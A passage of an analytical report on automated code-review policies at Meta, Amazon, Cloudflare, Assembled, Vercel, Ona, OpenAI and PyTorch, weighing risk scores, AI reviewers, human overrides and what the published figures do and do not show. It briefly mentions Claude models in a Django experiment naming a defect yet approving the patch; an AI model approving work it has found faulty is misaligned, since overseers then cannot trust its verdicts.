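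RADAR sorts changes by source and applies different checks to each group. Many of the automated changes come from an AI agent that follows runbooks, which are stored prompts that each cover one kind of task, such as removing unused code. Others come from codemods, programs that make similar edits across many files.

| Source of the change | What Meta vets beforehand | Cut-off on the risk score | AI review of each change |
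|---|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | The codemod | None | No |
| Codemod that uses a language model | Its configuration | Lowest-risk 20% | Yes |
| AI agent with a trusted runbook | The runbook's 60-day record | Lowest-risk 50% | Yes |
| AI agent with another runbook | The runbook's 60-day record | Lowest-risk 20% | Yes |
| Human author | Role, on-call duty and, for interns, time at Meta | Lowest-risk 5% | Yes |

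Human authors face the strictest cut-off, probably because a person may submit almost anything, while a runbook repeats one narrow task and builds up a track record. An engineer who submits AI-drafted code under their own name may also count as a human author, since Adams and colleagues say the two groups are not clearly separated.

To qualify, a runbook must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days. It must also have low revert and rejection rates, and enough merged changes to make the record meaningful, though the paper doesn't give a minimum. Meta limits each runbook to between 10 and 2,000 changes a day. At 10 a day, a runbook produces 600 changes in 60 days. Even if none of them caused an incident, the rule of three implies that the true incident rate could still be as high as one in 200.

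Meta does not use RADAR for open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes–Oxley law on financial reporting, or anything that already requires extra reviews. It permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or target sensitive areas. For human authors, it also excludes certain file types, paths and phrases, and any change that a reviewer has already rejected.

A language model then reads the change and sorts each edit into a safe or a risky category. Safe edits include comments, added tests and refactoring that doesn't change the program's behaviour. Risky ones include large structural changes and suspected bugs or security holes. RADAR accepts the change only if every edit is safe and the model rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. The paper gives no figures on how often the model is right when it rates its confidence at 8.

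Automated changes that pass wait for a set time before they merge, and a person can reject them while they wait. A human author whose change passes can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change meets a stricter standard, nobody has to review it. The author can always ask for an ordinary review instead.

Each organisation within Meta can choose its own cut-offs. One set the limit for automated changes so loosely that the risk score had effectively no influence and the decision depended on the AI review.

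#### The Diff Risk Score

The Diff Risk Score is a machine-learning model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Meta first used it to decide which changes could merge during code freezes, periods when teams stop most merges. In an example from Adams and colleagues, a cut-off that flags 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents.

Suppose 100,000 changes include 100 that cause incidents. The 10,000 flagged changes contain 60 of them, a rate of 0.6%. The other 90,000 contain 40, a rate of 0.044%. The flagged changes are therefore 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident:

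(60% / 10%) / (40% / 90%) = 13.5

Even so, 9,940 of the 10,000 flagged changes would cause no incident. People can use a score like this to decide where to look, but they can't identify the bad changes from the score alone.

RADAR instead uses the changes with the lowest scores. If risk never rises as the score falls, the lowest-scoring 50,000 changes contain at most 22 of the 100 that cause incidents, and the other 50,000 contain at least 78. The low-scoring half would then cause less than a third as many incidents as the other half, even if both had the same review.

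#### A fiftieth of the incidents

Meta reports that RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The merged changes were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. This is good evidence that the rollout did not cause widespread failures, but it doesn't show that automated review is as good as human review, because Meta chose the changes for their low risk.

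An invented example shows how much that choice can matter. The second column counts only the changes that would cause an incident if nobody caught them.

| Invented example | Would cause an incident | Caught | Incidents per 100,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 low-risk changes, AI review | 20 | 10 (50%) | 10 |
| 100,000 other changes, human review | 2,000 | 1,500 (75%) | 500 |

The AI-reviewed changes cause one-fiftieth as many incidents as the human-reviewed changes, even though the AI reviewer misses half of the dangerous changes and the human reviewers miss only a quarter.

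To compare the two fairly, Meta could send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes at random, and they leave measuring the rate of escaped defects to future work. They mention in a footnote that experts examined every incident, and the experts apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This is more direct evidence than the ratios, but Adams and colleagues don't report how many incidents there were or how the experts decided. People who already know that a change caused an incident may also find it hard to judge what a reviewer without that knowledge would have seen.

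Another weakness is that Meta calculated the ratios from all the changes RADAR reviewed, including those that never merged and so couldn't need reverting. If all the reverts came from the 331,720 changes that RADAR merged, and every change in the comparison group had merged, the revert rate for RADAR's changes would be just over half that of other changes instead of a third.

The paper also doesn't break the totals down by source, so it is unclear how many of the changes an AI model drafted. Meta's runbook agent was merging about 3,000 changes a week. At that pace it would have taken more than two years to merge all 331,720 changes, so many of them probably came from codemods or human authors.

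#### Doubling the cut-off

During the rollout, Meta relaxed the cut-off from the lowest-risk 25% of changes to the lowest-risk 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this let RADAR approve more changes without reducing safety. They report a current approval rate of 60.31% but no earlier rate to compare it with. The revert and incident ratios cover all 535,290 changes, so they can't show what happened after Meta relaxed the cut-off.

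The new cut-off added only the changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles, so those were the ones to examine. Even if they caused three times as many incidents as the changes below the 25th percentile, the average for all of RADAR's changes could still look excellent. Other rules and models were changing at the same time, as Adams and colleagues point out, so even a before-and-after comparison would have been hard to interpret.

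The paper also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change, but a time can't fall by more than 100%. The figure may mean that human-reviewed changes took three or four times as long. The reported 35% drop in the median time that changes spent waiting for and under review is easier to interpret.

### Senior approval at Amazon

In March 2026, Amazon began requiring a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which relies on the Financial Times. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had told staff that the availability of the site and its infrastructure had been poor. An internal briefing described a series of incidents with wide effects and linked them to changes made with generative AI.

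Amazon has said that only one of the outages was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. This doesn't entirely contradict the briefing, because an engineer can act on bad advice from an AI tool without using any code it wrote. But if Amazon's account is right, closer review of AI-written code would not have prevented any of the outages.

The rule sorts changes by seniority and by whether AI helped. Seniority may be a poor predictor of catch rates, since years of experience made no significant difference in experiments by Braz and colleagues, though senior engineers may still do better on systems they know well. Engineers who want to avoid the queue also have a reason not to mention AI assistance.

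The rule could also take up a lot of senior engineers' time. Suppose the invented team with four domains required a senior's approval for every change, and the seniors caught half of the defects that the first reviewers had missed. They would read 852 approved changes to stop 12 defects, or 71 changes per defect. Half of the team's escapes are in access control, so a rule for that domain alone would stop six of the 12, and the seniors would read fewer than 200 changes.

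### Cloudflare's blocking reviewer

At Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, an AI reviewer can stop a merge. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes up to seven specialised reviewers, each of which looks for one kind of problem, such as security holes or slow code. A coordinating model removes duplicate and doubtful findings, then decides according to a written scale:

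| Findings | Decision |
|---|---|
| None, or only suggestions | Approve |
| Some warnings, but no risk to production | Approve with comments |
| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Withdraw any earlier AI approval |
| Any critical finding or risk to production safety | Block the merge |

A finding is critical if the fault would cause an outage or an attacker could exploit it. Writing this definition down helps with the problem seen in the Django experiment, where Claude models often named a defect and approved the patch anyway. It does not remove the problem, because a model still decides how severe each finding is.

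Cloudflare uses a change's size and file paths to decide how many AI agents review it. A change of up to ten lines in no more than 20 files gets two agents, including the coordinator, and one of up to 100 lines gets four. Anything larger gets the full set, as does any change to a file whose path suggests security, such as one in a folder named "auth". Cloudflare also exempts database migrations from the filter that hides machine-generated files from the reviewers.

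Any human reviewer at Cloudflare can force an approval by commenting "break glass". Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, people did so 288 times, or in 0.6% of 48,095 merge requests, GitLab's name for pull requests. Most of these merge requests had nothing to override, so the low figure Cloudflare is proud of is not a false-alarm rate. If the AI reviewer had blocked 5% of them, the 288 overrides would be 12% of the blocks. Some overrides were probably for urgent repairs rather than AI mistakes, and some engineers may have complied with a mistaken block because that was quicker than arguing.

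Cloudflare reports 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review, but no catch rate. It says it kept the number of findings low so that engineers would read them. It doesn't present the system as a replacement for human review, and says AI reviewers struggle with subtle timing faults and changes that break other systems.

The same reviewer also enforces the company's written engineering standards. According to Reimann's *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*, a new standard produces only recommendations at first. Once Cloudflare moves it to an "enforced" stage, the reviewer can withhold approval or block the merge if a change breaks one of the standard's mandatory requirements. The initial stage gives teams time to adapt, and could also let the company count false alarms before they delay any merges.

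In about four months the reviewer flagged nearly 230,000 violations, and almost 16,000 of them (7%) led it to withhold approval. A violation is not always a defect. One of the standards requires engineers to document an interface in a particular format, and code that breaks this rule may work perfectly.

### Automatic approval at smaller companies

Wang (2026), in *Code review bottlenecks*, describes a system at Assembled, a customer support software company. The median wait for a first review at Assembled had grown from 3.5 hours in December 2025 to more than 16 hours in May 2026. The company started by automatically approving code changes that changed only tests, but there were just a handful of these a week.

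In the current system, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 review each change separately. A third agent reads both reviews and applies the company's approval policy. To be approved, a change must alter fewer than 1,000 lines and have a good description, evidence that it works and a design that follows existing patterns. Changes that touch authentication, billing, permissions or the handling of passwords and keys still go to a person.

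Assembled put more work into checking its system's decisions than most companies have described. During the trial, the team that owned the policy reviewed every change, compared its decisions with the system's, and found that the first version was too strict. After the wider launch, the team checked approvals every day at first and then less often. Wang doesn't report how often the team and the system disagreed, so people outside the company can't calculate a catch rate from the comparison.

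Within three weeks of the full launch, the system was approving 43% of all merged changes. Assembled was merging 2.4 times as many changes as before it adopted coding agents. Reverts stayed at 0.8% of changes, and weekly bug reports fell by 27%.

Wang cautions that the period is too short to be conclusive, since users take time to report bugs. The steady revert rate also averages over a changing mix of changes, because refactoring grew 7.5-fold and large changes 3.5-fold. Without separate rates for automatic and human approvals, a fall in one group could hide a rise in the other. Because volume grew to 2.4 times its earlier level, the same rate also means 2.4 times as many reverts.

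Engineers also adapted to the policy by splitting up large changes and adding screenshots and test results so that the system would approve them. This probably made the changes easier for people to review as well. But a size limit can also encourage people to divide a risky change into pieces that each look harmless. Assembled tracks each engineer's approval rate, partly to find anyone who is manipulating the system.

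*58 percent of prs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a similar rollout at Vercel, a web hosting company. For about three weeks, an AI agent labelled the risk of each change without affecting merges, while Vercel compared the labels with its own assessments and adjusted the prompt. The agent then posted its labels with reasons, and engineers could mark the labels as incorrect. After both stages, it began approving low-risk changes automatically, but high-risk changes still need human review.

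This tests whether the agent and the company agree about risk, not whether the agent finds defects. A change to a button's wording may be correctly labeled low-risk and still contain a mistake.

Stark reports that the software company Ona spent two weeks looking for changes that its AI agent had reviewed and that the human reviewer approved without adding anything. Most of these changes were small, passed their tests and touched nothing sensitive, so Ona wrote a policy for automatically approving changes like them. Authors can't classify their own changes as low-risk.

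A reviewer who misses a defect also adds nothing but approval, so this evidence doesn't establish that the review wasn't needed. The invented team's reviewers approve 852 changes, including 24 defective ones, and Ona's method would count all 852 as cases where human review was unnecessary. Stark also mentions that people accept 88% of the agent's comments, but that figure doesn't measure how many defects the agent misses.

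### OpenAI's security review

Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026), a summary of an article in The New Stack, says that every OpenAI engineer's pull request goes through an automated security review that can stop a merge without human intervention. OpenAI has confirmed that it automatically reviews every internal pull request and that many engineers run the reviewer before they submit their work, but the report of the blocking power is second-hand.

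According to Four Signals, OpenAI's review models are "superhuman" on benchmarks for correctness and security, but the summary gives no scores. It also doesn't mention who can override a block or how OpenAI tracks mistaken blocks.

A mistaken block wastes more time than a mistaken comment. In the earlier example of a defect that would take two hours to repair, a comment was worth making if the defect was at least 21% likely to be real. If a false alarm blocks the merge and wastes two hours instead of 20 minutes, the defect has to be at least 54% likely to be real to justify blocking. A reviewer should therefore require a higher probability to block than to comment.

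### Open-source rules

Open-source projects accept changes from strangers, so many of their rules concern the contributor. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has separate rules for outsiders' code and for its own maintainers' code. According to its playbook (PyTorch, 2026), the project did not accept unreviewed AI-generated code in its main repository as of May 2026. In the playbook, PyTorch also announced an open-source version of RADAR, which would approve changes only from maintainers who already had the right to approve changes to the affected files.

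The project said it intended only to speed up changes that were already easy to review, not to lower its standards. By November the system was in use under the name GreenLight, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

The playbook's evidence for this is that RADAR's approvals inside Meta have been good. But RADAR excludes open-source code at Meta, so its published record doesn't cover the kind of project GreenLight serves. The restriction to maintainers limits the danger, since maintainers could already approve someone else's change to the same files. But an AI reviewer may still be the only one to check a maintainer's AI-drafted change.

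Other projects have simpler rules. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. A disclosure rule helps a project measure AI-drafted changes separately, but it doesn't catch defects by itself.

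Rahman and colleagues also asked practitioners when an AI-authored change deserves a reviewer's time. Respondents did not reject such changes outright, but they wanted a limited scope, reasons that fit the project, evidence beyond passing automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code after the merge. They suggested limiting where people may use AI, requiring stronger evidence for riskier changes, controlling the review queue, and sending each change to the owner of the affected code.

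These rules are mainly meant to stop contributors from passing their work on to reviewers. They might also raise the catch rate, since a reviewer who understands a change's purpose is more likely to notice if it does something else. The survey recorded what people said they preferred, so it can't show whether the rules have that effect. Even a well-explained change can be wrong, and Rahman and colleagues note that some correct changes are very hard to review.

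### Catch rates, seniority and file paths

| Policy | What decides how a change is checked | Published evidence for the rule | Who can override it | Outcome reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Source, record, risk score, excluded code | Past incidents and reverts | The author, or a person who rejects the change before it merges | Reverts and incidents |
| Amazon | Seniority and AI assistance | Outages whose cause is in dispute | Not reported | Not reported |
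| Cloudflare | Severity of AI findings, size, file paths | None | Any human reviewer | Findings and overrides |
| Assembled | Size, subject, evidence of testing | Comparison with the policy team's verdicts | Engineers can ask for another review | Reverts and bug reports |
| Vercel | AI risk label | Comparison with the company's own risk assessments | Engineers can dispute a label or request a review | Share merged without human review |
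| OpenAI | AI security findings | Benchmark results, without figures | Not reported | Not reported |
| PyTorch | The author's approval rights, risk of the change | Experience inside Meta | Not reported | Not reported |

None of these policies has a published catch rate for its reviewers. Meta's policy is the most closely tied to the outcomes of earlier merges, while Assembled and Vercel measured agreement between people and an AI. Agreement is weaker evidence because a person and an AI may both overlook the same flaw, such as a missing permission check.

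A rule based on file paths can still be sensible, because the path often indicates how much harm a mistake would do. The invented shop can test such a rule with the reasoning it used to set its threshold for re-derivation. If an ordinary human review costs $40 and people catch 36% of the defects an AI reviewer misses, as they did on the public bugs in CRBugBench, the shop can calculate how good the AI reviewer must be before human review costs more than it saves.

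| Invented shop | AI catch rate above which human review no longer pays |
|---|---|
| Access control | 99% |
| Database migrations | 98% |
| Service endpoints | 86% |
| Web interface | 7% |

The shop can sort three of its domains by file path without measuring anything. It should keep human reviewers on access control and migrations, since no AI reviewer is likely to reach a 98% catch rate there, and almost any AI reviewer is good enough for the web interface. For service endpoints, the decision depends on the measured catch rate. If the AI reviewer caught 20 out of 20 planted endpoint defects, the shop could be 95% confident that the rate was above 86% for defects of that kind.
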